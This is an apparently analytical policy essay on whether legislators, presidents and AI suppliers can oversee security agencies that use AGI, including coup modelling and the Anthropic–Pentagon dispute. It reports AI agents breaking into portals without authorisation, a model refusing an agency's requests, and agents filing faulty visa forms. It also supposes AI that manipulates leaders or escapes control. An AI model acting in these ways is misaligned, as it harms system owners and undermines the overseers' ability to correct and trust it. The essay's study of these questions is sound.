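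Most legislatures could not lawfully receive such a notice today. Malik and colleagues compared six oversight bodies and found that laws that let legislators see secret material often exclude current operations.

| Body | Could it receive the notice now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes, for covert action | Military cyber operations go to other committees, in quarterly briefings |
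| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | No | The prime minister and the committee must agree that the operation is not part of an ongoing one |
| Australia's joint intelligence committee | No | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France's parliamentary delegation | No | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Germany's control panel | Partly at best | The armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
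| India's defence committee | No | It has no legal right to secret briefings |

This is the researchers' own reading of the laws. Three runs of a language model also found that only one of the six clearly qualified, but the researchers say this is no substitute for a second human reader. They recommend a rule closer to Canada's, which lets a minister block a review of a current operation if the review would harm it. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

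The proposal partly answers Patel, because an authorisation has a date even if the system then runs for years. But it covers only offensive cyber operations, so it would not apply to an AI that read citizens' mail. The researchers want the law to attach the duty to the authorisation itself, because if the duty depended on an internal finding, a government could avoid it by declining to make one.

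The Australian breach suggests that legislators also need reports after something goes wrong. OpenAI had assigned the model a task about public statistics and had not authorised anyone to break into a portal, so a notice written when the task was assigned would have described harmless research. Australia is considering a duty to report cyber incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. If a security agency had the same duty, it would have to find the incident and report itself.

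An outside body could look for incidents without waiting for the agency to report them. Deeks proposes an expert board that would be independent of the agencies and have access to classified information, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel supports the idea, but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and far more resources to do this work. The president dismissed three of that board's members in 2025, which suggests that a new board on the same model could lose its experts whenever a president objected to their findings.

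## Whether leaders could still overrule an agency that has AGI

When overseers discover that an agency has misused its AI, someone still has to make it stop and punish the people responsible. J. Edgar Hoover kept his job as FBI director partly because politicians did not want to fight him, so he faced little penalty for misconduct. AGI might give a director the same protection without the decades Hoover spent building his files and reputation. It might instead make agencies more obedient to leaders than they have ever been.

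### From superintelligence to AGI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States should not race China to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think a race could start a war or produce an AI that nobody controls. They also think that a successful project could end American democracy, and this part of their argument has four steps:

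1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every other state.
2. Very few people would control it. They might belong to a company or to "part of the US national security establishment".
3. The same power would work at home, so a coup by these people would be far more likely to succeed.
4. Existing checks could not bind them.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a shorter version of the argument in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. For the fourth step, they ask how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled superintelligence, and how courts could enforce their rulings against it. They conclude that the traditional limits on executive power would become "merely advisory".

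They take their first premise from their opponents and do not defend it themselves. They argue that anyone who wants to race because of that premise should accept what follows from it. They add that the premise holds only if superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence and arrives as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Someone who doubts either condition can reject the conclusion.

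The third step also needs more support. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, but the bomb did not give the officials in charge of it comparable power over Congress. Katzke and Futerman could answer that superintelligence would be much more versatile. They suggest that it might neutralise nuclear deterrents through cyberattacks, and a system that could disable a foreign army's weapons this way could probably also disable the police in Washington.

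Katzke and Futerman wrote about superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a decisive advantage. But with AGI, they say, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, and being first to develop it might matter less. Similarly, if the FBI had AGI but so did the Justice Department, the congressional committees and the newspapers, the FBI would have no decisive advantage over any of them.

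AGI might lead to superintelligence, though. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI governance at the research organisation Forethought, told Gultasli that he sees perhaps a 50 percent chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that keeps getting faster. Davidson thinks better software alone could drive the loop, without new chips or data centres, so outsiders might not notice it. An agency that got AGI first and used it to start such a loop could end up in the position Katzke and Futerman describe. But the agency would need a great deal of computing power and expertise, most of which companies now have.

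An agency can escape control by making the consequences of overruling it worse than leaders are willing to accept, even without superintelligence or a coup.

### Three sources of leverage

Leaders may come to depend on the agency's analysis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. If a security agency ran the system that briefed the president, overruling the agency would mean rejecting the best analysis available and taking the blame if he was wrong.

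Faster crises would make this dependence worse, because a president would have little time to get a second opinion. Davidson imagines political crises unfolding about ten times faster than they do now, so that taking a day to decide would be as damaging to a government as a ten-day delay is today.

A very persuasive AI might add to the agency's influence. To guard against such persuasion, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that the person who can halt the training of a government's AI should not interact with the model while on duty. This precaution doesn't show that any AI could manipulate a president, who has other advisers and interests of his own. An agency may not need such an AI. The FBI influenced Lyndon Johnson's picture of the antiwar movement by choosing what to emphasise, and he already wanted to believe the picture it gave him.

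The agency might also hold damaging information about its overseers, which AI could help it obtain by breaking into their computers. Davidson told Gultasli that Anthropic had trained its model Claude Mythos to be a good software engineer, and that it turned out to be exceptionally strong at hacking too. At the time of the interview, Anthropic was reportedly holding the model back from wide release for that reason, and as far as Davidson knew, the American government was the only government with direct access. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal.

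These cases show that AI can get into systems whose owners thought they were secure, but they are weak evidence about blackmail. Agencies seeking material for blackmail have mostly lacked the staff to go through what they collect, rather than ways to collect it. The experiments on anonymous accounts, which cost $1 to $4 per search, are therefore better evidence than the break-ins. At that price, one search for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost at most $2,140. Finding a particular politician's secret accounts is a different task from the one the researchers tested, but searches are cheap enough that an agency could run many that fail.

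As with Hoover's files, a politician might hold back because of what he imagined the agency knew. AI could also make real evidence less frightening, because a politician confronted with a genuine recording can now claim that a machine made it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Finally, the agency may seem too valuable to disrupt during a race with another country. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. A president who believed that coming second would leave the country permanently at China's mercy would be very reluctant to suspend the agency running such a programme or dismiss its director.

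Katzke and Futerman deny that such a race is inevitable. They describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their numerical example, both countries score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. They suggest that national intelligence agencies could help verify an agreement by monitoring the other side's energy use and construction.

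A security agency would have a conflict of interest in telling the president whether there was an AGI race with China, because it would gain money and protection from one. Its analysts could overstate the threat without lying, since the evidence would usually be ambiguous and missing a Chinese project would embarrass them more than reporting one that didn't exist.

The race is probably the strongest of the three sources of leverage, because it only requires a president to believe that the agency's work is urgent. It doesn't depend on misconduct or on capabilities that AI has not yet shown.

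Suppose these pressures halve the average penalty the invented agency expects, from 40 to 20, as fear of the director did in Hoover's case. The expected penalty then falls to 4, again below the net gain of 6, so the agency opens the mail. To deter it again without restoring the penalty, overseers would have to raise the chance of discovery above 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3.

### Why AGI might strengthen the leader instead

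All this assumes that the AI serves the agency. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that it would serve the ruler instead. A government that depends on human police, soldiers and spies can't antagonise them too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. AI weakens both checks by doing work that used to require these people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if people succeed in controlling them, don't build independent power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of personal conviction.

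Hoover had an independent power base in his agents, his files and his reputation. If an AI system had done most of the FBI's work and had answered to the president, a director would have had much less leverage in a dispute, because the president could have dismissed him and kept the system running.

Davidson makes a similar argument about officials who resist quietly. A president who ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality today would depend on hundreds or thousands of people to carry it out, some of whom would question the order or delay it. But developers could design AI for "complete obedience", and Davidson expects political leaders to want this, just as they expect a gun to fire at whoever it is pointed at. Their motives might not be sinister, since AI would look cheaper and more efficient than a civil service. He sees an early version of this thinking in DOGE, Elon Musk's project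 to cut back the federal bureaucracy.

A fully obedient system might give a president more control over a security agency. Nixon dropped the Huston plan after Hoover objected to it. Such a system would not have objected, so Nixon would have had more control of the FBI and the public would have had less protection from him.

The running example shows both effects. Suppose the leader has an AI that reads all the agency's records and reports to him, so that he would discover an unauthorised operation nine times out of ten. With the penalty at 40, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 40 = 36. That exceeds the net gain of 6 from opening the mail, so the agency would not open it against his wishes. But if he wants the mail opened, he will not punish anyone for it, and only the courts and the legislature might. If they have a 0.1 chance of finding out and can impose a penalty of 20, the expected penalty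 is 2, and the agency opens the mail.

A leader with this much control over his agency might also need the public less. Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-powered states with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. They also think AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before facing pressure from them. An elected leader in that position might stay in office without the voters' support, and his control over the agency would then no longer be civilian control in a democratic sense.

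There are good objections to this prediction. The record of the FBI and the CIA suggests that their officials rarely refused improper orders, so replacing them with AI might give a leader less new power than Davidson fears. A president also has no easy way to tell whether an AI is loyal to him. He would have to ask engineers, and if they worked for the agency, he would be relying on the people he wanted the AI to control.

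AGI might also give neither side more power. In one future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians formally make the decisions and oversight boards still exist, but neither can really control the interconnected AI systems that carry out policy. The president and the agency's director might both be approving recommendations they couldn't check. It would then be hard to say who had decided anything, which is the first question to answer when distinguishing autonomy from capture.

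### The guardianship dilemma

Political theorists have long worried about a related problem, that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a mathematical model to show that the usual account of this dilemma is incomplete, because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, and he decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards faces a threat from outside the government. The general stays loyal if

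**T ≥ (s ÷ c) × [s ÷ (s + 1) − (b + c)]**

Here T is the strength of the threat. The general's strength, s, is his resources multiplied by his competence, on a scale where the ruler's defences against a coup equal 1. His benefit from the existing order is b, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1. The last variable, c, is what he loses by attempting a coup. A coup succeeds with probability s ÷ (s + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability s ÷ (s + T).

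Suppose an invented general has s = 4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, so a coup would succeed with probability 0.8. If the threat has a strength of 12, he has a 0.25 chance of defeating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to him and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.1, so he stays loyal. If the threat has a strength of only 4, his chance of defeating it rises to 0.5. Loyalty is then worth 0.25 and a coup is worth 0.3, so he attempts one. He stays loyal if the threat's strength is at least 8.

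A serious threat therefore makes the general more loyal, because power is worth little to someone who will probably lose it to an invader. In the model, if the ruler knows how serious the threat is, she can always work out how strong an army she can safely give him. That army may be weaker than she would like, but no coup happens.

The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If she thinks the threat is probably small, she gives him few resources, and he is loyal but may be too weak to handle a large one. If she thinks it is probably large, she gives him more. But if it turns out to be small, he has the means to overthrow her and little to fear from the threat afterwards.

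Intelligence agencies specialize in estimating threats, so the gap in knowledge between them and the leaders they report to is likely to be especially wide. The general in the model only knows more than the ruler, but a real agency also writes the reports its leaders read. An agency that reported a close race for superintelligence would probably receive more computers and more freedom. If it knew that the rival was actually years behind, it would be in the same position as the general who faces a small threat.

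McMahon and Slantchev's model is about people, and it assumes that every general would like to rule. Obedient software would want nothing for itself, so a leader would have to fear the person instructing it rather than the software. That person takes the general's place in the model, with better odds of seizing power.

One reason is that the general would need fewer accomplices. McMahon and Slantchev note that plotters have to recruit people in secret and win over or neutralise the units outside the plot, which may be why very large armies seldom attempt coups. If AI halved the cost of a coup in the example, from 0.1 to 0.05, the general facing a threat of 12 would no longer be loyal, because a coup would be worth 0.15 to him and loyalty still 0.125. He would stay loyal only if the threat were 20 or more.

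AI also has more uses than most military equipment. McMahon and Slantchev's model treats all resources as equally good for fighting enemies and for overthrowing the ruler, although they admit that submarines, for example, are little use in a coup. The assumption fits AI better than it fits a navy, because an AI that can analyse a foreign government's messages can also analyse the cabinet's.

But AI could also narrow the gap in knowledge between a leader and the agency. A leader with access to the raw intelligence and her own system for analysing it could check the agency's estimates. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's beliefs about the threat get closer to the general's.

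If the software did not obey, the dilemma would apply to the software itself. It might be worse than with a general, because a leader could not count on money, honour or the fear of prison to influence it. A comment posted under *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that anyone who tried this would have to trust the AI, because most people would oppose him and he could not easily use them to keep it in check. A leader who had replaced an agency's independent-minded officers with AI would have a milder version of the same problem.

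### What decides who gains

Whether AGI would help the agency or the leader depends largely on arrangements that a government can choose.

| | Favours the agency | Favours the leader alone | Favours civilian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the AI its instructions? | The director and the agency's engineers | The leader's personal staff | Officials within legal limits, on a record that overseers can read |
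| Who else has equally good AI? | Nobody | Rival agencies that all answer to the leader | Rival agencies, legislators and courts |
| Who controls the computers? | The agency | The leader's office | More than one body, each able to stop the system |

A legal right to instruct an agency would not be enough to control its AI. Pakistan's prime minister has formal authority over the ISI, but an AI run by ISI officers would presumably serve the army chief, as the officers do. An American president would have more real authority, but by default the agency's staff would write the AI's instructions. A leader who wanted the AI to serve him would have to put his own people in charge of it, and other overseers should probably treat that as a warning sign.

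Rival agencies can help a leader by criticising each other, as they did when Harry Truman rejected Hoover's plans for foreign intelligence. This works less well if only one of them has the best AI. Davidson told Gultasli that concentrating more computing power brings disproportionate gains, and that no government will want to rely on a model "half as intelligent" as the best one. He therefore expects a few very large projects. Rival agencies might use copies of the same model, which would give them equal access but also the same blind spots.

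Giving agencies equal access to AGI would not be enough to prevent capture if they all answered to the same president. Congressional committees and courts would need comparable systems, and enough access to the agencies' records to use those systems.

### Dividing authority over a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what safeguards would be needed if the American government brought AGI development under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. She proposes a civilian-led board of technical experts, with binding authority from an act of Congress. The board would have to approve each major step by a supermajority:

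- starting to train a large model
- moving from the first phase of training to the next
- using the finished model inside the project
- giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power

The project would need a supermajority of the board to go ahead, so a divided board would stop it by default. That is sensible, since the project's leaders and the government would usually be pressing to continue.

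One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for appointing the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. She doesn't say how large the supermajority should be. If an AGI board of five followed the same rules and needed four votes, members of the president's party could not approve a step on their own. Her AGI board would have considerably more power than the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations.

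She also wants to separate functions within the project. An internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. Another team would estimate the risks but have no part in managing them, because people who want to go ahead tend to see less danger. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

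These safeguards would make it harder for a director to hide a dangerous model, but they would do much less to stop the project from misusing a safe one. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses to other parts of the government, so the board could properly approve a reliable, obedient model that the agency then used to read senators' mail. She says that concentration of power deserves serious thought but is outside her scope, although she lists internal power grabs among the crises the project should plan for.

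Congress could apply the same principle to how an agency uses its AI. For example, the law could require approval from both a court and an office outside the agency before the system searched for information about a legislator, a judge or a journalist. The system could block the search until it had both approvals. This would work only if the agency's engineers could not remove the requirement, so changes to the software would also need divided approval.

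The division also has to be real. Separate teams inside one secret project could end up like the FBI's inspectors under Hoover if one director decided their promotions. A board appointed by the president would be safer from the director but not necessarily from the president, especially since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals. Congress could choose some of the approvers, though a president might challenge that in court as well.

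A race would make all of these arrangements harder to maintain. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests were inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of falling behind. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a rushed project would allow enough time or be open enough for proper political oversight.

A more practical weakness is that the president would depend on the project's own staff to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let him order an immediate halt to any training run. But she would also cut the data centres off from outside networks for security, so he couldn't shut them down remotely, and the order would have to go through a designated member of the project's staff. If that person delayed or refused, the president would have to send someone to the building. Halting a training run would also not stop the project from using models it had already finished. A second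 body outside the project, with its own people on site and its own means of cutting the power, would make the president's order much harder to ignore.

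## Who supplies the AI and who can withdraw it

A president who wanted to stop a government-run AI project would depend on the project's staff. But in late 2026 companies build the most capable models, so a security agency that wants to use one depends on a supplier. The supplier might forbid some uses of its model, notice misuse or withdraw the model. Its ability to do these things depends on how the agency gets the model.

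### Three routes to a model

An agency can use a frontier model as an ordinary commercial service, sending requests to computers that the AI company runs or rents. The company keeps the weights, and it can monitor the requests, change the model and close the account. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, used the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and it refused some requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

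For secret work, an agency can have a copy of the model on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, describes this arrangement. Anthropic gives a model to the Defense Department or one of its contractors, and the department and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot see what officials ask the model, change the copy or shut it down. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. These facts come from Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government did not rebut.

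The government could also build its own model, as in the central project that Hastings-Woodhouse considers. No outside company would then have a say in how an agency used it.

| | Commercial service | Copy on a classified network | State-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The company | The company, and whoever hosts the agency's copy | The state |
| Who sees the usage? | The company and the agency | The agency, and perhaps the host | The agency, and perhaps the project that built the model |
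| Who can change the model's behaviour? | The company | The company, by training a new version that the agency accepts | The state's engineers |
| Who can cut off access? | The company | The agency or the host | Whoever controls the state's computers |

If an agency has a classified copy of a model, the company can still end its contract or withhold new versions. The agency's copy would keep working until someone other than the company deleted it, though it would fall behind newer models. The agency could retrain the copy only if its engineers could access the weights.

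### What the agencies use, and under what rules

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department has had a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed officials to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

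At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In April, news reports cited in the court's order said the NSA had begun to deploy Claude Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had told its units a month earlier to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The public has information about only some of the AI systems that security agencies use. Patel notes that a National Security Memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, but did not require them to publish the lists. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security do publish information about some of their other AI systems.

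A framework that accompanied President Biden's memorandum prohibited certain uses of AI, whoever supplied the model. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove human judgement from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum required the officials who oversee AI in each agency to report to the agency's head every year and to publish as much of the report as practicable.

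The executive branch set these rules for itself, and Deeks, whom Patel quotes, points out that nobody else had imposed any substantive rules on national security AI. A president can therefore change these rules without Congress, as attorneys general loosened the FBI guidelines of 1976. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. In July, Patel still described the memorandum's requirements as current.

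On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". His order stopped suppliers from adding their own prohibitions but kept those that already bound the department. It also makes the limits depend heavily on the president. If he withdraws a prohibition that exists only as executive policy, the use is lawful unless a statute or the Constitution forbids it.

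### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon had already demanded these terms from Anthropic in autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people on their own.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The experiments on anonymous accounts support this last point, because identifying someone from scattered posts became cheap without any change in the law.

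Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse, because a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation.

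Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

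More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security were among the agencies that cut off the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

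### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond first.

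The government changed its account of the danger during the case. In a March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the summer, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

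On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that this law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress meant "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" to count as a supply chain risk.

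The two courts' views of the technology are compatible. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access or change a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has it, while the appeals judges worried about what the company trains into Claude before then. But the Pentagon tests each new version, so it has some chance of finding unwanted refusals before it relies on the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings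 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work, but this ruling does not stop other agencies from using those products. Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic went much further than his lawyers were willing to defend. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

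### Whether a supplier can check an agency

Many people find it wrong for a private company to limit what an elected government does, since voters can't elect or remove executives such as Amodei. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes a brief in which the institute supported the Pentagon and argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

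This objection is weaker when an agency has a choice of suppliers. A company that declines to sell for a particular purpose does not stop the government from achieving it another way, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different model. But if only one company had AGI, it would in effect decide, through its terms, what the agencies could do. Davidson predicts a few very large AI projects, which makes that a realistic worry.

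The objection also depends on elected leaders and the law actually setting the limits. The Pentagon insisted on the words "any lawful use", but an agency's own lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful. The surveillance court approved the NSA's collection of telephone records for years before an appeals court ruled it unlawful. The Pentagon may have insisted on this wording only because it objected in principle to a supplier setting limits, so its insistence doesn't show that it planned mass surveillance. Voters and legislators at least learned from Anthropic's refusal that existing law might permit more than they expected.

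Suppliers can plausibly see misuse of a commercial service that overseers cannot, which is a common argument in their favour, but they cannot see how a classified copy is used. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, so it had to trust officials to keep to the contract. With the secret access that Michael feared in his memorandum, Anthropic would have been a better check on the Pentagon but also a real security risk.

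Anthropic heard about one military operation that used Claude. One of its executives reportedly questioned the use of its technology in a conversation with a software contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still listed the question as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. A supplier that treats this as a precedent will be slower to ask how its technology is used.

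The running example shows why it matters whether the supplier can see how the agency uses the AI. When AI cut the cost of opening the protest movement's mail to 1, the agency's net gain rose to 9, more than the expected penalty of 8. Suppose the supplier can see the requests and has a 0.1 chance of spotting the operation and reporting it, independently of the overseers' 0.2 chance of discovering it. The chance of discovery is now 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The expected penalty rises to 0.28 × 40 = 11.2, which is more than the gain of 9, so the agency does not open the mail. If the supplier can't see the requests, the chance of discovery stays at 0.2 and the agency opens the mail.

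The supplier could also refuse to let its model do the work. That would stop the agency only if switching to another model reduced its payoff by more than 1, the net gain minus the expected penalty. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, which suggests that a replacement was easy to find. OpenAI's deal reportedly included its own safeguards. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

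The government's response also made it more expensive to refuse. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Trade associations for other contractors told the court that their members feared the same treatment. A supplier considering limits therefore has to make a calculation much like the agency's, and in this case the government it wanted to restrain could impose the penalty.

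Deeks counts technology companies among the "nontraditional checks" on national security decisions, along with foreign allies and state and local governments. But she warns that companies can worsen the double black box (secret agencies using opaque AI). They may be careless or dishonest about their training data, exaggerate how well their systems work, or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government. Patel doubts they will restrain agencies at all, because they have promoted AI as essential to national security and warned against regulating it.

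Patel wrote this before the dispute. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a limit, but the dispute otherwise largely supports her. Anthropic alerted the public, but it could not make the Pentagon keep the two restrictions, and it lost its place as a supplier when it insisted on them.

A better arrangement would separate technical knowledge from the right to decide. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each request. Congress could require agencies to send these scores to an inspector general, who could then ask to see the requests behind them. Congress could also write limits on domestic surveillance into law, so they would apply whichever company won the contract.

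Overseers also need a supply of AI that the executive branch can't interrupt. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as to executive agencies, under a deal with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. But that agency is part of the executive branch, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform as soon as Trump gave his order. If Congress bought its AI through the same agency, a president's quarrel with a company could leave legislators without the tools they were using to check him.

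### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. He had recently ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August. He therefore leads both the country's intelligence agencies and the discussion about how to regulate the companies that supply them.

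The task force has 120 days to report, which would be around the start of February 2027. Its charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One question is whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their systems' safeguards. At its first meeting, the task force reportedly asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

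The task force's formal job is to coordinate and recommend, but it may also have informal influence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. Most companies that want government contracts would probably listen to such a request.

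Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Hegseth is a member. If a supplier wanted to restrict how the Pentagon uses its model, two of its opponents, Michael and Hegseth, would also be helping to shape AI policy.

Formally, the task force puts AI policy under an elected leader. Trump created it, it reports to him and his chief of staff, and he can dismiss Clayton. Clayton spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer, not in intelligence, and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term.

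But the intelligence agencies have gained influence too. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that they had sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models. Some of this makes sense, since they know a lot about hacking and foreign spies. However, Clayton has a conflict of interest, because strict rules could slow the AI his agencies want. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". The same belief would make a president reluctant to discipline an agency during a race.

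The arrangement therefore looks more like presidential control than control by the intelligence agencies, which makes political capture a greater danger than agency autonomy. Congress and the courts have little part in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A future president could abolish or repurpose it without anyone's approval. The reported topics mostly concern AI companies' conduct. Unless the work on civil liberties covers the agencies' own use of AI, Clayton's report could recommend that companies disclose incidents to the government without recommending that security agencies disclose theirs to Congress.
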